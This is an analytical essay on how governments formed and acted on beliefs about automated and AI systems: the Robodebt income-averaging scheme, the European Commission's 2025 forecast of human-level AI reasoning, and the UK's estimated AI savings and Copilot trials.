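Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, by applying a fixed formula to their tax records. The system was rule-based and did not use machine learning. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses. We can therefore trace what individual officials and ministers knew, which nobody can yet do for the decisions about AI models in 2026.

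Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, reported in July 2023. Her overview of the scheme, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), mainly concerns the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and ran Robodebt, and the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law.

### How averaging created debts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office knew only what employers had paid the person over a longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, Human Services compared the tax office's records with its own and picked about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer provide details.

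Robodebt instead sent people a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference. If someone did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Whenever the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit, the system treated them as overpaid and raised a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty.

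Suppose, with invented figures, that a benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them, so she owes nothing. The system averages her A$26,000 income over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, which would have reduced her payment from A$500 to A$75. It therefore claims back A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525, and the penalty brings the total to A$6,077.50.

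The error would not have occurred if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to give the financial year. To disprove the debt, she might have needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

Robodebt's designers overrated its capability. Comparing the income someone reported with their average income can show which files are worth checking, but it cannot establish that the person owes money. Alignment was not the problem, since the averaging worked as its designers intended.

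### What Cabinet was not told

Officials saw the legal flaw before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a November 2014 email in which David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, called the proposal "flawed" because averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's lawyers also advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law.

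Ministers received a short version of this advice. On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a briefing, called an Executive Minute, to its minister, Marise Payne, and to the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison. In it, officials noted that, according to Social Services, the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

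By 3 March officials had drafted the New Policy Proposal, the document that would go to Cabinet. They left out averaging, and wrote that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March. It was one of 51 that Morrison's portfolio had submitted for that year's budget, so ministers had little time to consider each one.

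Even so, a careful reader could have noticed that officials still planned 866,857 reviews and that the expected savings had fallen only from about A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. Compliance officers could not have done that many reviews by hand, so the savings depended on automatic averaging.

Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed that averaging had been dropped or that the plan no longer needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), which reinvestigated parts of the affair, is more charitable to some officials. Compliance officers had sometimes averaged a person's income as a last resort, after looking for better evidence. Both inquiries accepted that two Human Services officials honestly saw no difference in principle between this practice and Robodebt. The commission found that two Social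 Services officials who had first insisted on legislation also came to share this view during March 2015.

The officials may have been sincere, but the belief was also convenient, because without it the government would have needed a law that retrospectively changed people's entitlements. Holmes thought such a law would certainly have met opposition in Parliament.

### Warnings after the launch

Human Services staff tested the method by hand in 2015. Only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to use averaging against most people once the system was automated. Nobody properly evaluated the trials. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notifications a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system.

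The press soon ran many stories about wrong debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the Minister for Human Services, Alan Tudge, and explained why averaging produced inaccurate debts. Tudge's office therefore had a correct description of the flaw about three months after the full launch. But the government attacked its critics in the media and maintained that the system had not changed. Bill Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that set up the inquiry, recalls in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that Morrison gave Parliament the same assurance after becoming prime minister.

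The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that averaging was allowed "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. The department sent the Ombudsman this advice but not the advice from 2014. When he pressed for the 2014 advice, officials sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the problem.

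In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. His findings reflected what officials had chosen to tell him. They were therefore selective, like a vendor's hand-picked test result, but more persuasive because they came from an independent watchdog.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to help repair the system. PwC had largely finished a critical report when the department told it that no final report was necessary. The department paid the rest of the fee anyway.

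The most authoritative early warnings came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts. Its members set aside a number of debts because averaging a person's income could not by itself prove what they had earned. Human Services corrected those individual cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It should have referred the rulings to Social Services, which could have considered an appeal, but did not until mid-2018. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders could see that the department kept losing on the same point.

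After that referral, Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In August 2018 the firm sent a draft concluding that the law did not permit averaging. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

### What forced the correction

Two Federal Court challenges to debts in 2019 finally forced the government to act. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court made a declaration to the same effect.

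On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. This was about five years after the first legal advice, and almost three years after the point when Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme. The following year the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In November 2020 it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start.

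Some of those 381,000 people had probably been overpaid. The government had to repay them as well, because averaging could not show who owed money or how much. The scheme also never produced the predicted savings, partly because the department had to bring in many temporary staff when the online system failed.

### Findings on senior officials

Holmes referred five officials and Morrison to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The chapter became public nearly two and a half years later, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The two inquiries reached different conclusions about three of the officials.

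| Official | Royal Commission, 2023 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, Human Services | Helped word the Cabinet proposal, knowing that it left out averaging and the legal problem | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
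| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice that she expected executives not to want | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet and told PwC not to deliver its report | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had deliberately told Social Services officials that the plan would not involve averaging, when he knew averaging was central to it. The commission was not satisfied that he meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that no legislation was necessary. It found that Wilson left the 2014 advice out of the first reply to the Ombudsman and gave misleading explanations in the second. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because courts could not use some of their key admissions against them.

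The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Malisa Golightly, who administered the PwC contract, had probably told the firm, without Campbell's involvement, not to deliver its report. No document recorded the instruction. The commission inferred that it came from Golightly partly because she had repeatedly tried to influence the review's results and was "obsessively concerned" about criticism of her own role.

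### Findings on ministers

The main dispute about Morrison is whether a minister may rely on a final document that contradicts an earlier one he signed. Holmes thought he should have asked why Social Services had apparently changed its mind about legislation. She reasoned that Wilson would have told him Human Services claimed to have dropped averaging, and he could then have asked where the savings would come from. Holmes concluded that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

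The anti-corruption commission cleared Morrison of corruption and did not accept that he should have noticed the problem. It reasoned that departments often changed their positions while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final version as a guarantee that officials had resolved any disagreements. Morrison was not a lawyer, and other departments had reviewed the proposal without objecting. The commission also heard evidence that compliance officers had in fact used averaging as a last resort.

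These reasons make it plausible that Morrison honestly missed the contradiction. They are a weaker defence of how Cabinet worked, because if ministers treat the final document as a guarantee, whoever edits it can decide what they believe. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article, also criticises the commission for accepting self-serving accounts and for hearing witnesses in private. The commission had already explained that it heard them in private because the law allows public hearings only in exceptional circumstances, and it did not think this case qualified.

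Morrison apologised for the scheme as prime minister in June 2020, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) blames the departments and suggests that history would have been very different if Social Services had not withheld its advice about legislation. The department did withhold that advice from the Cabinet proposal, but the minute Morrison signed in February had included it.

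Holmes also criticised ministers who came later. According to the Goulburn Post, she found that Christian Porter, who succeeded Morrison at Social Services, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. She found that Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. The New Daily (2023) reported that Tudge told the inquiry he first considered whether the scheme was legal after reading about a court case in a newspaper. He also said he had no authority to overturn a Cabinet decision.

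After the report came out, Tudge said his lawyers had found no basis for a successful case against him, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. Stuart Robert, the minister when the government stopped relying on averaging, welcomed the report and said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down.

### Why officials kept the evidence to themselves

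The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which would leave officials less choice about what to pass on. Departments would have to attach to a Cabinet proposal any legal advice about the need for legislation, tell their most senior officials about significant tribunal rulings, and record why they had left any legal advice in draft. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealings with the Ombudsman.

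Holmes also proposed a legal framework for automated decisions, which is taking longer to establish. In September 2026, MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when a system had made a decision about them and to explain it. The House of Representatives was still considering the bill when the Vietnamese newspaper Tin Tức reported on it in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

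Such rules make it harder to withhold bad news, but they do not remove the reasons for doing so. The government wanted savings, and Morrison had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". One Human Services official shared a colleague's reservations about the proposal but felt under pressure to move quickly. Later, officials who admitted the flaw would also have had to explain why they had not raised it earlier. The government had the evidence against averaging from the beginning, but the officials who held it risked immediate blame if they passed it on, while their silence mostly harmed the people charged with false debts.

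## The European Commission's forecast of human-level reasoning, 2025

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told a conference that the Commission expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The Commission proposes the European Union's laws and budgets. Her forecast was about capability, and she did not discuss whether such a system would behave as intended. She relied at least partly on company executives with a commercial interest, whereas the ministers responsible for Robodebt had relied on officials who had the evidence and reasons to withhold it.

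### An argument for a flexible budget

Von der Leyen wanted the EU's next seven-year budget to leave more money free for unexpected needs. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given on 20 May, she said the current budget dated from 2019 and 2020 and had committed 90% of the money from the start, with less than 4% kept flexible. She gave AI as an example of what the budget's designers could not have foreseen. At the time, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but the Commission now expected it "already next year". She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

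The argument that it is risky to fix spending seven years ahead holds even if the new forecast is wrong, because if the expected date moved from 2050 to 2026 in about five years, at least one of the two dates was badly off. By saying "we expect", von der Leyen presented the new date as the Commission's own prediction, and she named no source for it. She could have said only that forecasts of AI progress had changed by decades.

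Von der Leyen also did not say which kinds of reasoning she meant or how close to human reasoning a system had to come. Later accounts made her claim stronger. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) summarises it as a forecast that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, treats it as a remark about superintelligence, a word she had not used.

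### Where the forecast came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the forecast and got an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission attributed the estimate to its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and cited four people. Three were chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. The fourth was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

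Combs and the scientists who later wrote to von der Leyen mention only the executives. If L'Indipendente is right about Bengio, they leave out the one academic on the list. Even so, the Commission's sources were weighted heavily towards companies that benefit when governments expect rapid progress.

Combs reports that the Commission also supplied quotations, but neither article reproduces the ones behind the forecast. Their exact wording matters because an executive might say that such a system is possible by 2026, and a speechwriter might turn that into something the Commission expects.

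The reply also contained a link generated with ChatGPT. The ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Commission had not disclosed its use of AI. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson answered that staff had guidelines and that "there is always human oversight". The link suggests that officials may have looked for some of the sources after the ICCL asked. If so, the list would be a poor guide to what von der Leyen or her speechwriters had read beforehand. The link does not show that the forecast itself came from a chatbot.

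### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex, and L'Indipendente counted more than 200 four days later.

The signatories called the executives' forecasts "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage quoted on the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). They argued that von der Leyen damaged the Commission's scientific credibility and fed a speculative bubble by repeating such claims without independent checks. They also worried about the Commission's staff, who have to judge the claims of companies they regulate and buy from. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they said no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning.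 Besides the retraction, they wanted the Commission to evaluate companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence.

A Commission spokesperson replied, in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, but saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", so its plans had to allow for different scenarios. This is a fair summary of von der Leyen's argument about the budget, but it is hard to reconcile with her sentence about AI, which gave a date and said that the Commission expected it.

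### How much an executive's forecast is worth

The signatories had good reason to object to the Commission's sources, because a forecast is weak evidence if the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true. However, a source with a stake in the forecast can still be right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will approach human reasoning within a year. An executive would publicly predict this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so hearing the prediction should raise the official's estimate only to about 14%. Three independent predictions of this kind would raise it to 27%, but predictions from executives who share the same incentives and read the same research are not independent. A single prediction from a forecaster with nothing to gain, who would make it 60% of the time if it were true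 and 10% of the time if it were false, would raise the estimate from 10% to 40%.

The executive's motive is therefore a reason for the official to stay near 10%, but not to drop to zero. A critic who dismisses the forecast because of who made it also needs evidence about the technology.

Executives are still worth consulting because they can see unreleased models and internal test results. An official would learn more from those results than from a predicted date, though. The American legislators studied by Camp and colleagues were cautious with information from lobbyists. Von der Leyen did not tell her audience who had made the forecast, so they could not apply the same caution.

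Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, also echoed the industry. In one speech, he said that machines now surpassed people in intelligence and endorsed Huang. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, note that he offered no evidence for the claim. Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter, so their article is also an argument from one side of the dispute.

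### What the belief changed

The best-documented link is to the budget, because von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for flexibility. Two months later the Commission proposed a budget of about €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, which she called "more flexible" in her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*. The proposed budget would reduce the number of spending programmes from 52 to 16 and leave some of the money unallocated.

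She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, but this does not establish that it affected the proposal. Euronews (2025) reports that in July she defended the change by recalling how difficult it had been to react quickly to one crisis after another. The May speech also gave many other reasons, including the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and extreme weather. The Commission would very probably have proposed a more flexible budget even if nobody had mentioned AI.

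Critics also see the belief in the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), its programme for building up the European AI industry. Shrishak and Birhane quote a sentence in which the Commission expects the next frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan dates from 9 April, almost six weeks before the speech, so the speech cannot have influenced it. The same belief may have shaped both, but the quoted sentence includes no date for AGI, and the disclosure concerned only the speech.

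The European Commission's web page on the *AI continent action plan* lists €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models, and a goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Someone who expected AGI soon would support this spending, but so would someone who thought only that AI would be commercially important and that Europe had too few computers. Construction has also moved more slowly than the forecast. A year into the plan, the EU had 19 smaller "AI factories", but the gigafactories were still at the planning stage, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

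The third supposed effect is on adoption. In its Apply AI strategy, the Commission promotes an "AI first" policy, under which organisations consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. Shrishak and Birhane say the policy imposes AI on people regardless of merit. In the wording they quote, the Commission asks organisations only to consider AI, although staff may feel pressure to find a use for it. Shrishak and Birhane cite no document that connects the policy to the executives' forecasts.

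They also put the cost of GPT@EC, the Commission's own generative AI project, at about €7 million over three years. It runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. Those payments came before the speech and covered more than AI, so they don't count as spending prompted by the forecast. An official can also justify buying a drafting tool without any view on human-level reasoning, because the tool only has to draft well enough.

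### Checking the claim with three questions

*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), can help officials examine such statements. It recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a *criterion*, which a test can measure directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality that it cannot measure directly. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion, while intelligence is a construct. "Human reasoning" is also a construct, so an official has to define it more specifically. Von der Leyen's forecast could mean that by 2026 AI would answer difficult exam questions about as well as specialists, or, much more broadly, that it would match people at most intellectual work.

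Von der Leyen cited no test to support her forecast, and the signatories were right to object. An official who asked in May 2025 what had been tested could have waited for the Commission to produce a test before going any further.

Developers often support claims about a model's reasoning with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of the questions correctly, so a model that scores higher has outperformed them on this exam.

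In April 2026 the European Commission's AI Office held the first meeting of an expert forum on frontier models. On 15 July it published the findings of more than 100 experts in *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The experts said frontier models had struggled with basic tasks only about three years earlier and were now close to outgrowing the available tests. The summary names no benchmarks, scores or test conditions, so it supports a general judgement about progress better than a comparison with people on any particular task.

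Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high GPQA score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences it covers. The score is weaker evidence that the model can answer specialist questions in science generally, because the test leaves out subjects such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It provides very little evidence of general reasoning. To establish that, researchers would need to test more types of reasoning, compare the results with other established tests, and try the model on problems outside science, such as logical puzzles or philosophical arguments.

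A harder exam would have the same problem. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, does not show that a model reasons like an expert mathematician, who also needs common sense, adaptability and an awareness of their own thinking. Once models score near the top of a test, the test also can no longer measure how much they are still improving.

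Von der Leyen's date looks about right for the narrow version of the claim. The executives' forecasts were a poor basis for it, but the expert forum's findings are what we would expect if AI had approached human performance on exam-style reasoning by 2026. The broad version remains unproven, because a system could score highly on such tests without matching people at most intellectual work. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* suggests a later date for something close to the broad version. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and describes its arrival as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier.

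The signatories therefore had a stronger case about the Commission's sources than about the technology, because a lack of good evidence in 2025 did not make the forecast false. The Stanford questions have a similar limit. Salaudeen and colleagues designed them mainly for claims about what existing models can do, but a forecast also depends on the rate of progress. The Commission's weaker claim, that AI was advancing faster than older forecasts had suggested, has held up well. Bengio and colleagues, for example, report growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

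### Better sources for the next forecast

The expert forum is a clear improvement on the sources of the 2025 speech. The AI Office invited applications, published the members' names and included academic researchers and think tanks. But the forum included AI developers and investors, who may gain from some of its advice. Its members called computing infrastructure and the energy to power it the most urgent priorities for the next two years, and warned that the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe. That warning concerns *D*, the loss from waiting, and officials should examine it separately from the finding about capability. The AI Office notes that the report is not the Commission's official position, but the office plans to work with others to implement the recommendations.

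Officials can also consult scientific reviews from outside the AI companies, such as the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. RAND Europe wants the Commission's president to order a report on how Europe should prepare for AGI.

The difference between a test score and a broad claim about reasoning also matters for regulation. As Salaudeen and colleagues point out, Article 51 of the EU's AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify the risk of AI models. If those benchmarks miss what matters for safety, regulators could trust an unsafe model or restrict a safe one. For critical uses such as healthcare, the brief recommends that American policymakers require developers to state, before deployment, which claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid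 evidence for those claims.

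## The United Kingdom's expected savings from AI in government, 2024–2026

In January 2025, British ministers announced that digital technology, much of it AI, could be worth more than £45 billion a year to the public sector. Like von der Leyen's forecast, this estimate reflected a belief about what AI could do. It supported decisions about which tools departments should buy and which work they should automate. The government then published the results of trials of one such tool among its own staff, so we can compare what ministers expected with what officials found.

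### Where the £45 billion came from

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that "full potential digitisation" of public services would bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public spending. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the review to Parliament on 21 January. The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right* reports that the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered it. Savings reduce what the government has to spend, whereas productivity benefits free staff time for other work and don't lower the wage bill unless the employer also cuts posts or hours.

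In April a minister in the department, Baroness Jones, broke down the total in a written answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks would save £36 billion, moving services online £4 billion, and reducing fraud with digital checks £6 billion. She expected a "sizable proportion" of the savings to be cashable, meaning real money, but gave no figure.

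Her colleague Feryal Clark explained the method in a letter to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, a government technology unit had studied central government, the health service and the police, and officials then scaled up its results to the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the cautious estimate, and the upper estimate was £72 billion. Adding the other two items gives a range of £46 billion to £82 billion, which probably explains the 4–7%. Clark did not say when the benefits would arrive. She also wrote that departments still had to work out the projects' costs, so the £45 billion is the benefit before costs.

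The published figures do not show how much of the total depends on AI. The £4 billion from moving services online is ordinary digitisation. The £36 billion includes simplifying processes as well as automating them, so it mixes AI with simpler remedies. The review's findings suggest that the simpler remedies matter a great deal. At the time, 47% of central government services had no digital route, and the environment department ran more than 500 services on paper forms. Such a department could save a lot of work with a web form. Richard Pope, a former civil servant turned consultant, told the committee that AI had become "synonymous with savings" even though better design and traditional digital processes could also save money.

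Officials also had to estimate how much work AI could take over. POLITICO obtained some of their figures through a freedom of information request. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports that officials classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, as routine, along with 48% of executive officers' work. They assumed AI could do this routine work. But some routine tasks require a person to inspect a building or take responsibility for a decision, and others depend on records that AI systems cannot access. In the review's survey of public bodies, only 27% of respondents thought their data gave them a full view of their operations.

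Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some quick gains from large, simple tasks. She said much of the rest would come from projects that might each save 1% after a year and a half of investment, and that these would use people who could have been doing other work.

### How ministers used the figure

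*Automating 'routine tasks' could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says* (Dunton, 2025) reports that Kyle called the £45 billion a "jackpot for the public sector". In a speech that Pinsent Masons summarised, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that digital reform could bring "£45 billion savings in efficiency". He also announced a rule that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital technology or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. Listeners could easily have thought that the government would be able to spend the whole £45 billion elsewhere.

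The Treasury was more careful and left the figure out of the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets. When a member of Parliament asked why, the Treasury minister Darren Jones said the £45 billion was a long-term estimate of potential benefits, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). The government therefore promoted the figure in speeches without counting on it in its spending plans.

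Within five months, ministers also went from describing £45 billion as a minimum to describing it as a maximum. In January they put the benefits at "over" £45 billion, and in April Clark presented the largest component as a conservative estimate. In June she told Parliament that the analysis had found "up to £45 billion", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025).

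A department that takes six more months to test a tool loses only what that tool would have saved in those months. The review's description of the benefits as "unrealised" can also make this loss look larger than it is. A minister who thinks that each year without AI costs £45 billion will set *D*, the loss from waiting, too high and accept a system on weak evidence.

### Asking ChatGPT what AI can do

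In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector workers' tasks and save a fifth of their time, according to 404 Media's *AI Finds That AI Is Great In New Garbage Research*. The institute's paper, *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce*, suggested that a government could use such gains to cut the public workforce by about a sixth, or a million people. Clark attributed the £45 billion to the government's own analysis, so the institute's study is a separate estimate.

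The researchers used O*NET, an American database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They had ChatGPT judge how much AI could help with each task, then used British employment data to apply those judgements to the public sector. According to 404 Media, they had decided that it would be too hard to base the prediction on interviews with experts.

This is weak evidence about real savings because nobody observed any work. ChatGPT predicted how useful AI would be for a task from a short description of it. Its training data contain much speculation about AI, including by people who sell it, and it may have repeated the common view. The descriptions also leave out much of what determines whether a tool saves time in a British office, such as old software, incomplete records and the need to check the output.

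The institute defended the method as a form of the "wisdom of the crowd", since a language model draws on the accumulated knowledge in its training data. But a crowd does well when its members make different mistakes that cancel out. If 1,000 people independently estimate the time AI would save, and each is typically wrong by 30 percentage points in either direction, their average will typically be wrong by only about one point. If one model rates 1,000 tasks and overestimates each by 10 points, the average will still be 10 points too high, and adding more tasks will not reduce the error.

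The institute's better defence is that it compared the model's estimates for two professions, management analysts and project management specialists, with a study of people doing closely related tasks. This is the right kind of check, but it provides little support for the estimates for nurses or police officers, because both professions it covered consist largely of reading, writing and planning, which suit a language model unusually well. The institute also found that the net benefits were only somewhat sensitive to the cost and speed of introducing AI. That calculation assumes the time savings are correct, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT rated the tasks correctly.

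The Government Digital Service's *Digital and Data Benefits Framework 2026* (2026) later used a similar method. A language model identified more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions and scored how far current AI tools could automate or assist with each. Using the government's own job descriptions is better than using American ones, but the model's scores could still be consistently too high or too low.

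The service estimated savings of £6.3 billion a year for the civil service. It classed only £1.1 billion, or about 17%, as a potential cut in costs and the other £5.2 billion as productivity gains. If the same proportion applied to the £36 billion from automating routine tasks, only about £6 billion would come from lower costs. The service also equated the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours. That values an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

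### Two trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Trials with real staff are better evidence. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) explains that the Department for Business and Trade took part with 1,000 licences and also carried out its own evaluation. The two sets of findings therefore concern the same product in the same months, and some of the same people.

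| | Cross-government trial | Business and Trade evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20,000, in 12 large organisations | 1,000 licences; about 300 people agreed to data analysis |
| Selection | Licences shared out in line with the number of staff in each department | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random |
| Measures | Usage data, and users' own estimates of time saved | Usage data, diaries, interviews and observed exercises |
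| Comparison with staff who had no Copilot | None behind the time-saving figure | None |
| Main result | 26 minutes saved per person per day | Small time savings on most tasks; no evidence of higher productivity |

The 26 minutes a day is users' own estimate of the time they saved. They had to guess how long their work would have taken without Copilot, and people who enjoy a tool may well overestimate how much time it saves. The Government Digital Service reported that the result was consistent across grades and professions, which makes it less likely that one enthusiastic group produced it, but people in every grade can make the same misjudgement. The service also equated 26 minutes a day with nearly two working weeks a year. This understates the annual total, which over 220 working days is about 95 hours, or roughly two and a half weeks.

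The Department for Business and Trade's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* used a wider range of evidence. Evaluators collected diaries, interviewed staff and watched people carry out exercises, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*. Copilot saved the most time on written work, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with it than without it. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) quotes the evaluation's main conclusion, that the department "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* adds that the quality and accuracy of the output varied considerably between tasks.

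The department's study design also had limits. Volunteers are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, which should have biased the results in Copilot's favour. Fewer than a third of the licence-holders agreed to have their data analysed, and they may have differed from the rest. The department chose some participants at random to make the sample more representative, but it did not compare them with similar staff who had no access to Copilot. It could not easily have distinguished a small rise in productivity from no rise.

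### How staff can save time without producing more

The trials all found that Copilot saved people some time on some tasks. They differ on whether the saved time led to anything useful, and only the business department tried to find out. Productivity is what staff produce for each hour they work. Someone who drafts an email ten minutes faster becomes more productive only if they use those ten minutes to get more done, or do the same work in a shorter day.

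Even if staff do save 26 minutes a day each, their office's output could stay the same. In an office of 17 people, the savings would total about 7.4 hours a day, equivalent to one person's work. But that time is spread across 17 people in pieces of a few minutes, and the manager cannot cut a post unless the others can take over all of that person's work. The staff might instead use the time to check Copilot's drafts, improve their own or take a longer break. If each report then waits two weeks for a minister's approval, writing it faster will not get it published sooner.

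The business department's finding also doesn't show that Copilot failed to raise productivity. Three months may be too short for managers to reorganise work around a new tool, and much of what officials produce, such as advice to ministers, is hard to count. A better trial would offer licences to everyone who wanted one, choose at random who got them first, and compare the two groups on something countable, such as how many benefit applications they decided correctly in a week.

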